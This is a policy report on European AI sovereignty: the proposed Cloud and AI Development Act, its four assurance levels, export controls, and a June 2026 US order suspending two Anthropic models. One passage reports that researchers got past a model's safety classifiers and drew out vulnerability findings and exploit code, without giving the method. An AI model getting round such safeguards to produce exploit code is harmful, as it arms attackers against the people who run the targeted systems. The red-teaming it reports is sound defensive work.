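# Can jurisdictional rules secure a region's access to frontier AI, or do physical compute constraints dominate?

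## What access to frontier AI is, and what the two sides claim

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. In late 2026 a few US companies make most of them, and governments elsewhere want to be sure that their ministries, hospitals, companies and researchers can keep using them. The European Union hopes that law can provide part of that assurance. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which would sort cloud and AI services for the public sector into four levels of sovereignty. Critics argue that access depends on chips, memory, electricity and capital, much of which lies outside Europe, and that certifying services does not produce any of these. *Build AI, Don't Block Access*, a May 2026 brief from the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a research centre in Portland, Oregon, makes that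 case at length.

### Weights, compute and APIs

An AI model is a set of very large files containing numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, which means running huge amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusting the weights until the output improves. Training a frontier model takes thousands of accelerators (chips specialised for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs) working together as one machine. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. A single answer needs little processing, but a service with millions of users needs large clusters of accelerators for as long as it runs. "Compute" means the processing power behind both training and inference, including the data centres that house the chips and the electricity that powers them.

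Anyone who has a model's weights and enough compute can run it. Most makers of frontier models therefore keep the weights private and sell access over the internet through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a request to a data centre run by the maker or a cloud company and receives an answer. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, though Google, Meta and the French company Mistral also publish some.

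### Three routes to a model

Most European users access frontier AI through an API. This requires almost none of the region's own hardware, since the accelerators belong to someone else, but it depends heavily on the laws of more than one country. The buyer's state has to let the data go to a foreign company. ICLE points out that a flat ban on transferring personal data to non-EU firms would close frontier APIs to many ordinary businesses, regardless of chip supply. The maker's state has to allow the sale, and the maker has to be willing to sell. Some US companies serve their models from data centres inside Europe, which keeps the data nearby, but the maker still controls the weights and can withdraw the model.

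A government or company can instead run a model's weights on hardware in the region. With an open-weight model, the law matters mostly at download. The user needs a licence, which the developer normally grants on publication, and after that nobody can remotely recall the copy. The hardware is the harder part, ranging from an old gaming GPU for a small model to clusters costing millions of euros. France already does this for its civil service. David Amiel, the French minister for public accounts, told a parliamentary inquiry that an AI assistant built on Mistral's models runs on servers of the French cloud company Outscale (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 46*, 2026). The servers hold SecNumCloud, the French state's security certificate. Ten thousand officials were testing the assistant in May 2026. The accelerators in such a data centre still come from abroad, under the export rules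 of the states that control them.

Training one's own model removes the need for anyone else's weights. It also needs by far the most hardware, all in one place and again for every new generation. In *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper, Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) put the US share of the world's AI compute at around 75%, China's at 15% and the rest of the world's at roughly 10%. They conclude that most countries cannot train frontier models. A law that confined European laboratories to European clusters would make this route even harder. According to ICLE, Mistral would then either train abroad, which would defeat the law's purpose, or train smaller and weaker models.

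### What "secure" can mean

People who call a region's access to frontier AI secure or insecure may be referring to any of three properties. Confidentiality means that nobody abroad can read the data users put in. Continuity means that nobody abroad can stop the service. Capability means that the service is as good as the best available anywhere. A service can have one of these without the others, and much of the European argument comes from people defending different ones.

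Microsoft's cloud products for governments can offer confidentiality without guaranteeing continuity of service. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford University survey by Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), reports that customers can keep their encryption keys outside Microsoft's cloud, so that Microsoft cannot read what it stores for them. Holding the keys does not keep the servers running. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, and Meinhardt and colleagues read the promise as an admission that the companies could be subject to such an order. That reading seems right, since a company that could not be subject to one would have no reason to promise to fight it.

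| Route | Can anyone abroad read the data? | Can anyone abroad stop the service? | Does it match the best models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US frontier model through an API | Often: the provider handles the requests, and US authorities can demand data from it | Yes: the maker, the cloud company or the US government | Yes, while it runs |
| Open weights on hardware in the region | Depends on who runs the data centre | Not the copy in hand, though new chips and new releases can stop coming | No |
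| Model trained in the region | Depends on who runs the data centre | Not the finished model, though chips for the next one can stop coming | Not so far in Europe |

### The case against legal definitions

ICLE starts with a contract that the Commission awarded in April 2026, worth up to €180 million over six years, for cloud services to EU institutions. The Commission graded the bidders on SEAL, its own scale of legal and operational sovereignty. Three of the four winners reached SEAL-3, meaning their services "cannot be blocked by a non-EU third party". The fourth, which operates through S3NS, a joint venture of the French defence group Thales and Google Cloud, reached only SEAL-2. ICLE then looked up the winners in ClusterMAX, the consultancy SemiAnalysis's ranking of cloud companies. It rates how well they run large groups of AI chips, including how often the machines fail, how fast the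 network and storage are, and how soon a customer can start work. Only one of the four winners appears in the top three tiers. Just three companies in those tiers have their headquarters in the EU, and one of them, Nebius, came out of the 2024 break-up of Yandex, a company of Russian origin.

The two rankings show that a legal grade gives no information about capability, so a buyer who needs both has to check each separately. They do not show that the Commission bought badly. The tender was for managed platforms on which customers run ordinary software, and ICLE concedes that such a tender need not pick the companies that are best at AI clusters.

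ICLE also argues that a rule shutting out foreign providers would leave European users with less computing capacity, at least for some years, while the excluded companies would sell to other customers. Europe could try to develop better providers, but according to SemiAnalysis's figures, other buyers had already reserved the most advanced chips, the memory they use and most rentable capacity, in some cases through 2027.

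How much a region would lose depends on its route to frontier AI. In SemiAnalysis's model, with hourly prices held equal, the total cost of a large training run is about 15% higher on a third-tier cluster than on a second-tier one. For an inference service, the difference is under 1%. A government might well accept either in exchange for control. Losing frontier APIs altogether would be far more serious, and ICLE's warning rests mostly on that possibility. But ICLE was writing before the proposal came out, and it reported that the Commission meant to restrict only sensitive public-sector data and leave private companies alone. ICLE mainly opposes a "categorical" rule that would bar providers by nationality across the market. It says the French government and a group of European cloud companies had been pressing for such a rule.

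ICLE does not disclose its donors. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles US advocacy groups, found in tax filings that ICLE received $592,000 from the Charles Koch Institute in 2021 and, in 2022, $125,000 from the Sarah Scaife Foundation and $100,000 from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group. Google is very probably a donor too. Its *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*, a 2025 list of the groups to which its US policy team gives the most, includes an "International Policy Network (IPN)" but gives no amounts. ICLE's legal name is International Policy Network US, and the London think tank of the same name closed in 2011. The Intercept's *Tech Money Lurks Behind Government Privacy Conference* (2016) reported that the think tank directed by ICLE's founder, Geoffrey Manne, relied on Google funding. Google sells cloud services that a strict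 rule would exclude, so readers have reason to be wary of ICLE's emphasis. The tender results and the rankings come from other sources and do not depend on ICLE, although ICLE relies heavily on a single consultancy for its market figures.

Others with less of a stake in one bill take a similar view of self-sufficiency. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) call full sovereignty over every layer of AI "structurally infeasible for almost any country" in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a joint report of the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels. Both institutes disclose donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Tanner and colleagues also describe the security motives for seeking sovereignty as often legitimate, and the opposing side begins from those motives.

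### The case for control

In March 2026 CISPE, a trade association of European cloud companies, organised a letter to the Commission with 25 signatories. The letter, *Joint Call for a Sovereign and Resilient European Cloud Policy* (2026), asks the EU to define sovereignty by control, meaning who owns the technology, who effectively directs the provider, and whether a foreign state's law applies to it. Having a data centre in Europe or a cybersecurity certificate is not enough to meet that definition. The letter gives the example of the US CLOUD Act, under which US authorities can order a US company to hand over data wherever the company stores them and however secure its servers are.

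The signatories want shares of public contracts for sensitive work to be reserved for European providers. Where no European service exists, they want a guarantee that the customer keeps control of its data and systems even when a foreign government interferes. The signatories are the companies that would win the reserved contracts, so this side is self-interested too. But they do not think law is enough, and in the same letter they ask for public investment in European sources of memory and chips.

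The French government's reasons are broader. Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI and digital affairs, testified under oath at the same inquiry and called for a European preference in AI and cloud services, with criteria such as where a company has its headquarters, data and staff. Amiel told the Assemblée nationale that 80% of what European companies and administrations spend on cloud and software goes to US firms. He said this exposes them to sudden price rises, foreign legal demands, and sanctions like those that had recently been imposed on a judge of the International Criminal Court. He also worried about capability, perhaps more than ICLE's account of the French position suggests. He said officials were already secretly using consumer AI tools because the tools work, and that a sovereign alternative nobody uses is a defeat.

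Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of the proposal, is more moderate. In *Technological sovereignty is not about isolation, EU digital chief says*, Bertuzzi (2026) quotes her as wanting "a certain capacity" in critical fields and no excessive dependence "on one company or one solution". Her main tool is public purchasing. Presenting CADA, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioner Jørgensen*, she denied that sovereignty meant protectionism and said Europe relies on non-EU providers for over 80% of its digital products, services and infrastructure. The bill also covers more than certificates. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), it addresses the EU's shortage of computing capacity as well as its dependence on foreign providers, so ICLE's choice between building and prohibiting does not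 describe it very well.

The two camps disagree less about the facts than about which loss to fear. ICLE would let member states set stricter rules for their own administrations, and Amiel told the inquiry that anyone promising a quick and painless exit from dependence was telling stories. ICLE fears a loss of capability, which would begin on the day a strict rule took effect. CISPE and the French ministers fear a loss of confidentiality and continuity. They worry about a "kill switch", meaning the power of a foreign government or company to stop a service that others depend on. That loss may never happen, but if it did, a government could do little about it at the time. *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*, from the British defence institute RUSI, judges that Brussels now thinks dependence is worse than the burden of acting against it.

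### The supplier state's law

The choice between jurisdictional rules and physical constraints leaves out a third factor that affects access, the law of the supplier's country. A US export control, for example, is neither a rule of the region's own nor a physical limit, because a European parliament cannot repeal it and US officials can change it quickly without anyone building or closing a factory.

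In January 2025 the US government issued the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule for AI chips that placed several EU member states in a middle group whose purchases would have been capped. Washington rescinded it within months, before the caps took effect. The threat to Europe's chip supply arose and ended without any change in Europe's own laws or the world's chip factories. In Kazakhstan, US controls on Nvidia chips significantly delayed the country's first supercomputer, Meinhardt and colleagues report. US law can also reach data stored abroad, through the CLOUD Act. In a memo of 23 November 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told US diplomats to challenge foreign objections to that act, according to an EconoTimes (2026) account of a Reuters report.

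Both sides recognize this factor but draw opposite conclusions from it. ICLE argues that access depends on being a trusted ally inside the US-led system of controls, and that Europe would get less if it defined itself against that system. CISPE argues that a sovereignty rule should remove exposure to another state's decisions. Which conclusion fits depends on how the supplier's state behaves and how much of that exposure a European rule can remove.

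Anyone judging a region's access can therefore start by asking who can switch a model off. The main evidence on this is the suspension of June 2026. The next questions are what the sovereignty levels require of a cloud provider and which threats a certificate stops. The physical questions are who controls the compute already in the region, who gets new chips and memory, and what the region's own law can change about power, permits and capital. Where those leave a gap, the remaining questions are how good a fallback open-weight and home-trained models are, whether reserving public contracts builds capacity, and what Europe holds that others need. The same checks apply to China, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea, which have each answered these questions differently.

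## Who can switch a model off: the suspension of June 2026

The first check is to list everyone who can lawfully withdraw a model from users in the region, and how fast each could act. The most worrying is the supplier's own government. A withdrawal by that government was hypothetical until June 2026, when the US used export controls to bar foreigners from two frontier models. By the end of that evening, no customer anywhere could use either model.

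### The order and its reversal

Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 went on general sale with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each request and block those that look like hacking.

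Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the US government. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic considered the finding minor and later reported that every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

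At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. The letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), immediately required a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's briefing *License to model* (2026). Lutnick also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued the same evening, Anthropic complained that he had given no specific details of the security concern.

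Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Some accounts wrongly say that only non-US users were cut off, including *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Bertuzzi, 2026) and *Dependence Day?* by the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body. The mistake matters because American customers had as much reason as Europeans to want the models back, which may not be true next time. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. A provider that can identify its users' nationality could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners, and the pressure inside the United States to reverse the order would probably be much weaker.

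Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, its best general model before Fable 5, as did competing US models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Customers could therefore switch to a slightly older model, though not always smoothly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies whose software automatically adopted the newest Claude model could see their services fail, and its *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to trace every internal tool that might be calling that model.

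Access returned in stages after two weeks of talks between Anthropic and US officials. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations named in an annex to his letter. The annex covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own platforms the next day, and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft soon after. Foreign partners in Project Glasswing came last. On the day the controls ended, only US organisations had Mythos 5 back, and Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government about partners abroad, who were apparently waiting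 for an approval that export rules no longer required.

Fable 5 was also a little less useful when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless coding requests and passes them to Opus 4.8. Some users soon complained of worse performance, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic also promised the US government that it would give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, quickly report serious jailbreaks (ways of bypassing the safeguards), and set aside staff and compute for joint research. European customers had no part in negotiating these changes or commitments.

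### The law behind the order

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, administers the Export Administration Regulations, which US companies must follow when they send sensitive goods or technology abroad. BIS usually controls a product by publishing a rule, but it can also send one company a private "is informed" letter saying that a particular export now needs a licence. Such a letter takes effect at once, without public consultation, and BIS had used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

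The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their approval to send a letter. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional committee in July that no interagency review had preceded the order to Anthropic. One department could therefore withdraw a model worldwide in an evening, by a letter that the government never published. Bloomberg obtained the text and printed it on 16 June.

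An export order could reach people inside the United States because of the "deemed exports" doctrine. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the country, the regulations treat the release as an export to that person's home country. Showing controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer in California, for example, can count as an export to India. The doctrine does not apply to permanent residents.

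Commerce had never before treated the use of an AI model as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which hold that remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. BIS still has all three on its website. The *Harvard Law Review* essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies the same reasoning to Fable 5, whose users send prompts and get answers but never see the model's weights, architecture or code.

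Commerce could reply that a model's answers leak technology too. In distillation, a rival laboratory asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, and Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export. Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government, that some individual answers might themselves be controlled technology if someone needs them to build a cyberweapon. But Lutnick had restricted the models as a whole, without naming any such answers or the controlled items they would help to build.

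The two provisions Lutnick cited are also a poor fit for an order this broad. One concerns exports that might help the military intelligence services of particular countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities give this worry a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using the provision to require a licence for every foreigner in every country. The other provision is broader and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, but it doesn't settle whether answering a prompt is an export.

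No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a legal software company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers, but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Members of Congress had also sent Lutnick questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The legal doubts offer European customers little protection, because Anthropic complied within hours and chose to negotiate, and the affair ended a week after the lawsuit began.

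Congress may also remove the strongest objection. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to restricted technology. The bill is mainly about Chinese companies that rent advanced US chips over the internet, but *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the think tank IAPS, notes that it could affect how BIS interprets its powers over AI models. The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

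BIS has already restricted rented chips without waiting for the bill. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world, including Europe, but European customers are not its target. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the same rule removed model weights from BIS's list of controlled items, where they had remained since the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025. The deletion protects European buyers less than it might seem to, because Lutnick did not rely on that listing in June and BIS can still send letters.

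### Reactions in Europe and at the G7

The European Commission responded two days after the order. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the cyber risks of the new models were a shared challenge and that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", Bertuzzi reports. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president behind CADA, said Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk, according to Newman's *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Renew Europe, the liberal group in the European Parliament, was blunter in *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (2026), which condemns President Trump's decision and calls for faster investment in research and computing capacity. The French AI and Digital Council wrote that the kill switch had been a threat until then and was now real.

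European leaders could also complain in person at the G7 summit, which opened in Evian-les-Bains, France, on 15 June. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". At the opening dinner, several delegates talked with Lutnick about a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to the most advanced US models. These partners could be countries or companies, according to a diplomat in The Star's *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that safe access was in both sides' interest because their financial systems are interconnected, as The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports. Emmanuel Macron said he expected progress within weeks, according to Reuters' *At G7,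 Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026).

The formal result was modest. In their joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and security experts to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Macron's forecast came true when the controls ended 13 days later, but it is hard to tell whether the allies had much influence on that. Lutnick credited his department's work with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic's account of the reversal does not mention the G7 either.

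European researchers agreed that the order was a warning but disagreed about how Europe should respond, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Some wanted a large joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

### Who else can withhold a model

The US government can also influence who gets a model before its release. On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary review of advanced models, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model" with the help of a classified test of hacking ability. The developer can then give the government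 access for up to 30 days before anyone else receives the model, and the two sides jointly choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order bars agencies from using the review as a basis for mandatory licensing.

The threat of export controls makes the review less voluntary than it looks. Kessler told Congress that companies which skip it now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". In June, OpenAI showed officials its GPT-5.6 models and, at their request, released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Everyone else had to wait until July. Such a delay is easier for a region to manage than a withdrawal because nobody depends on the model yet, but the region's banks and power companies may spend those weeks without a defensive tool that their US counterparts already have.

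In early August the administration and the AI companies agreed on the details of the review. The government will not publish them, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The thresholds and the list of trusted partners are secret too, so a European ministry has no public way to find out how to get on the list.

The maker of a model can hold it back without government involvement. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected government and technology partners, because it considered the model too dangerous for general release. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It had also delayed training its next model by at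 least six weeks. Europeans have no say in when such a pause ends, although it does not single them out.

European regulators can also cut off access to a model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, against the makers of general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the EU market, and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). National authorities have their own powers. In 2023 an order from Italy's data protection authority led OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks, longer than Fable 5 was unavailable. This is the only part of the problem that European legislators fully control, since they can decide how readily their own authorities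 may stop a US company from serving Europe but cannot make it continue.

| Who can withhold the model | How fast | What a European customer can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, by letter to the maker | Within hours | Sue in a US court, or wait for the maker to negotiate |
| US government, through the voluntary review | Before release, for weeks | Very little, since there may be no formal order to challenge |
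| The maker | At once, unless a contract requires notice | Rely on the contract, or change supplier |
| The European Commission or a national regulator | Depends on the procedure | Press for a change in the law; the maker can appeal to the courts |

### How much the case proves

The suspension is good evidence against the view that access depends only on physical compute. Lutnick's order alone made Fable 5 unavailable, while the chips, data centres and power supply that ran it were unaffected. More European hardware would not have restored access, because Anthropic held the weights. European law could not have helped either, since Anthropic is a US company and faced prosecution at home if it disobeyed, whatever certificate a European data centre held. The order would not have reached a model only if Europeans already had its weights.

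The damage was limited, though. Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks, and its users could switch to Opus 4.8 or another company's model. Those defending computer systems with Mythos 5, which had no close substitute, probably lost the most. Axios reports that the loss weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies.

Several things limited the damage, and a region cannot count on them again. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations had built anything important on it. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and tax offices had used for a year would be much more disruptive, even if the withdrawal lasted no longer. American customers had also lost access. Anthropic was preparing to go public, which gave it a strong reason to settle, and Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick end because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole US AI industry. That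 concern would probably still apply to any future order, which is the most reassuring point for Europe.

The government's reason for singling out Anthropic also affects how much a second US supplier would help a European customer. Anthropic had been in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon since February over limits on the military use of its models, and *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the order as punishment. If they are right, the customer can reduce the risk considerably by keeping contracts with two or three US companies. If the order was the start of a general policy on models that are good at hacking, a second US supplier would give much less protection, because the same officials could stop both. The staged release of GPT-5.6 points towards a general policy, since OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the government. On the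 other hand, GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout June, although Anthropic said that model could find the same flaws.

A public body that uses US models should therefore plan for losing the newest one for several weeks at a few hours' notice. It can prepare by testing its software on an older model and on a competitor's, and by turning off automatic upgrades for anything important. A long suspension of all US models would be a different kind of emergency. The events of June show that US officials could attempt one quickly, but provide little evidence of how likely that is.

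## What Europe's sovereignty levels require of a cloud provider

European public buyers who worry about foreign interference often ask cloud providers for a sovereignty certificate. CADA would create one for the whole EU. The certificate's criteria cover where a provider keeps its data and staff, who controls the company and whose software it runs, but not who gets advanced chips or which AI models come to Europe.

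### From a French label to an EU bill

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, introduced the SecNumCloud certificate in 2016 and in 2022 added conditions meant to protect customers from foreign law. A provider must now have its headquarters in the EU, and companies from outside the EU may own no more than 24% of it individually or 39% together. A US hyperscaler therefore cannot get the certificate for its own services, though it can supply technology to a French company that qualifies.

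France wanted similar conditions in the EU's own certificate, the European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has worked on the scheme since 2019, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) on CADA, and published a first draft in December 2020. Later drafts reserved the highest grade for providers with European headquarters and owners. Several governments, including the Dutch and Irish, opposed this. A 2024 draft dropped the conditions, and France objected. The EU has still not adopted the scheme.

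CADA would address sovereignty separately from EUCS. In the bill, COM(2026) 502, the Commission writes that cybersecurity certification is not suited to sovereignty concerns. It plans to resume work on EUCS as a technical standard. An EUCS certificate would then be one of several conditions a cloud provider must meet for CADA's upper levels.

The Commission created the SEAL scale for its own purchases in its October 2025 Cloud Sovereignty Framework. The scale runs from SEAL-0 to SEAL-4 and covers eight objectives, among them legal exposure, supply chain, technology and environmental sustainability. The four winners of the April 2026 tender were Germany's STACKIT, France's Scaleway, and two groups led by telecoms companies, one by Luxembourg's Post Telecom and one by Belgium's Proximus. Proximus's group includes S3NS, the Thales and Google venture.

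The choice of S3NS was controversial. Thales controls the company, which runs its service from data centres in France with its own staff, but the cloud software comes from Google. ANSSI certified the service under France's SecNumCloud standard in December 2025, but it still got the lowest grade of the four winners. SecNumCloud focuses on who owns and operates a service. On the SEAL scale, a service also loses marks for depending on foreign technology. Critics think a service cannot be sovereign if Google writes its software and could stop supplying updates. Supporters reply that Google can neither read the customers' data nor switch the service off. CADA would allow this kind of dependence on a foreign supplier at level 3 but not at level 4.

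### The four assurance levels

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) list the criteria for each level. A provider must meet every criterion for its level, and a service at a higher level must also meet the criteria for the levels below it.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where must customer data stay? | In the EU, unless the buyer explicitly asks otherwise | As level 1 | As level 1 | Sensitive data in the EU, without exception |
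| Where must staff work? | Anywhere, with safeguards for support from outside the EU | In the EU | In the EU | In the EU |
| Must staff be EU citizens? | No | Only if the buyer requires it | Yes | Yes |
| Can a foreign company control the provider? | Yes | Yes, if the provider proves that its owner cannot get at the data or disrupt the service | No, unless the Commission has approved the owner's country | No |
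| Can the service depend on foreign software? | Yes | Yes, with code audits, blocks on remote interference and a migration plan | As level 2 | No, if a foreign company or state controls the software's development |
| Which cybersecurity certificate? | None, but the service must meet current standards | "Substantial" | "Substantial" | "High" |
| Who checks? | The provider itself | An independent auditor | An independent auditor | An independent auditor |

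Any US hyperscaler with a European subsidiary and European data centres could meet Level 1. The provider assesses itself and sends a statement with its evidence to a national authority. Small and medium-sized companies need only issue the statement. The strictest condition is that a foreign-owned provider must guarantee that its owner's country has no law requiring companies to report software vulnerabilities to the government before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has had such a rule since 2021, so this condition would probably exclude Chinese-owned providers even from the lowest level.

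A US-owned provider must prove much more at level 2. It must show that its parent company cannot use its control to restrict the service, and that no foreign state or company can read customer data or interrupt operations. It must also be able to ignore foreign sanctions that have no basis in EU or national law. The Commission seems to doubt that existing products can do this. It writes in the preamble to COM(2026) 502 that the European versions cloud companies now sell "do not address the core sovereignty issues". The bill still leaves level 2 open to those companies, and whether they qualify will depend largely on what auditors accept as proof.

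The annexes are inconsistent on this point. Annex II, which sets the criteria, allows foreign control at level 2 without any decision about the owner's country. Annex III, which lists the evidence an auditor should request, includes such a decision for every foreign-controlled provider at any level. An auditor who followed Annex III literally would keep US-owned providers out of level 2 as well. Annex III is only indicative, so this is probably a drafting mistake, but the inconsistency could determine whether the largest cloud companies can bid for much public work.

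Level 3 depends mainly on who controls the provider. Unlike SecNumCloud, CADA sets no fixed limit on foreign shareholdings. Auditors would examine everyone who owns at least 5% of the capital or votes, along with veto rights, board appointments, loans and long supply contracts that give a supplier similar influence. This test is harder to evade than a simple percentage limit, but its outcome is also harder for a company to predict. S3NS would have a good chance of passing because, under a note in Annex III, joint ventures between EU and foreign companies can qualify, apparently at level 3.

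S3NS would very probably fail at level 4, because Google decides how its software develops. At that level, no foreign company or state may have effective control over a component, which includes the ability to influence its maintenance priorities, security fixes or long-term future. Providers can avoid this problem by using open-source software, because anyone may copy and change the code, so a European company can maintain its own version. But US foundations host important projects such as Linux and Kubernetes (a program for managing cloud servers), and the annexes do not make clear whether a provider could rely on a foundation's version at level 4.

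At levels 2 to 4 the provider must also promise that nobody will use data from the service to train an AI system operated by a foreign company or state. This protection is valuable for an AI assistant, and ownership alone would not provide it.

Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* concludes that a provider's corporate structure and home jurisdiction affect which obligations it can meet more than its engineering does. This fairly describes level 3, where a US-owned provider fails however well it designs its service. It is less true of level 2, which requires technical barriers between owner and subsidiary, and of level 4, where a wholly European company could fail because of the software it uses.

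### The layers outside the certificate

Annex II explicitly excludes hardware. The servers must be in the EU, but their accelerators can come from anywhere, and the auditor does not assess whether the provider can buy more. A small European company with a few hundred old GPUs could hold a level 4 certificate even if it could not run a large model for a million users or replace its chips in three years.

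The certificate doesn't cover AI models either. Under the bill, remote access to an AI system counts as a cloud service, so a company offering a ministry an online chatbot would need an assurance level. That level applies only to how the service is delivered, because the bill's definition excludes the AI system and its underlying model. A level 4 cloud could therefore run a Chinese open-weight model, or a US company's closed model if the company were willing to hand over the weights.

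No criterion requires the maker of a model to release it in Europe or to keep supplying it. The closest one requires a provider to have a migration plan for foreign software in case a vendor fails or a foreign government restricts supply. Given the exclusion, this probably does not cover models. A ministry that wants such a plan for its AI assistant should put one in the contract.

Other parts of CADA deal with hardware, through faster permits for data centres and extra points for European components in some tenders. Neither measure affects a provider's assurance level.

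### Who assigns a level and who has to buy at it

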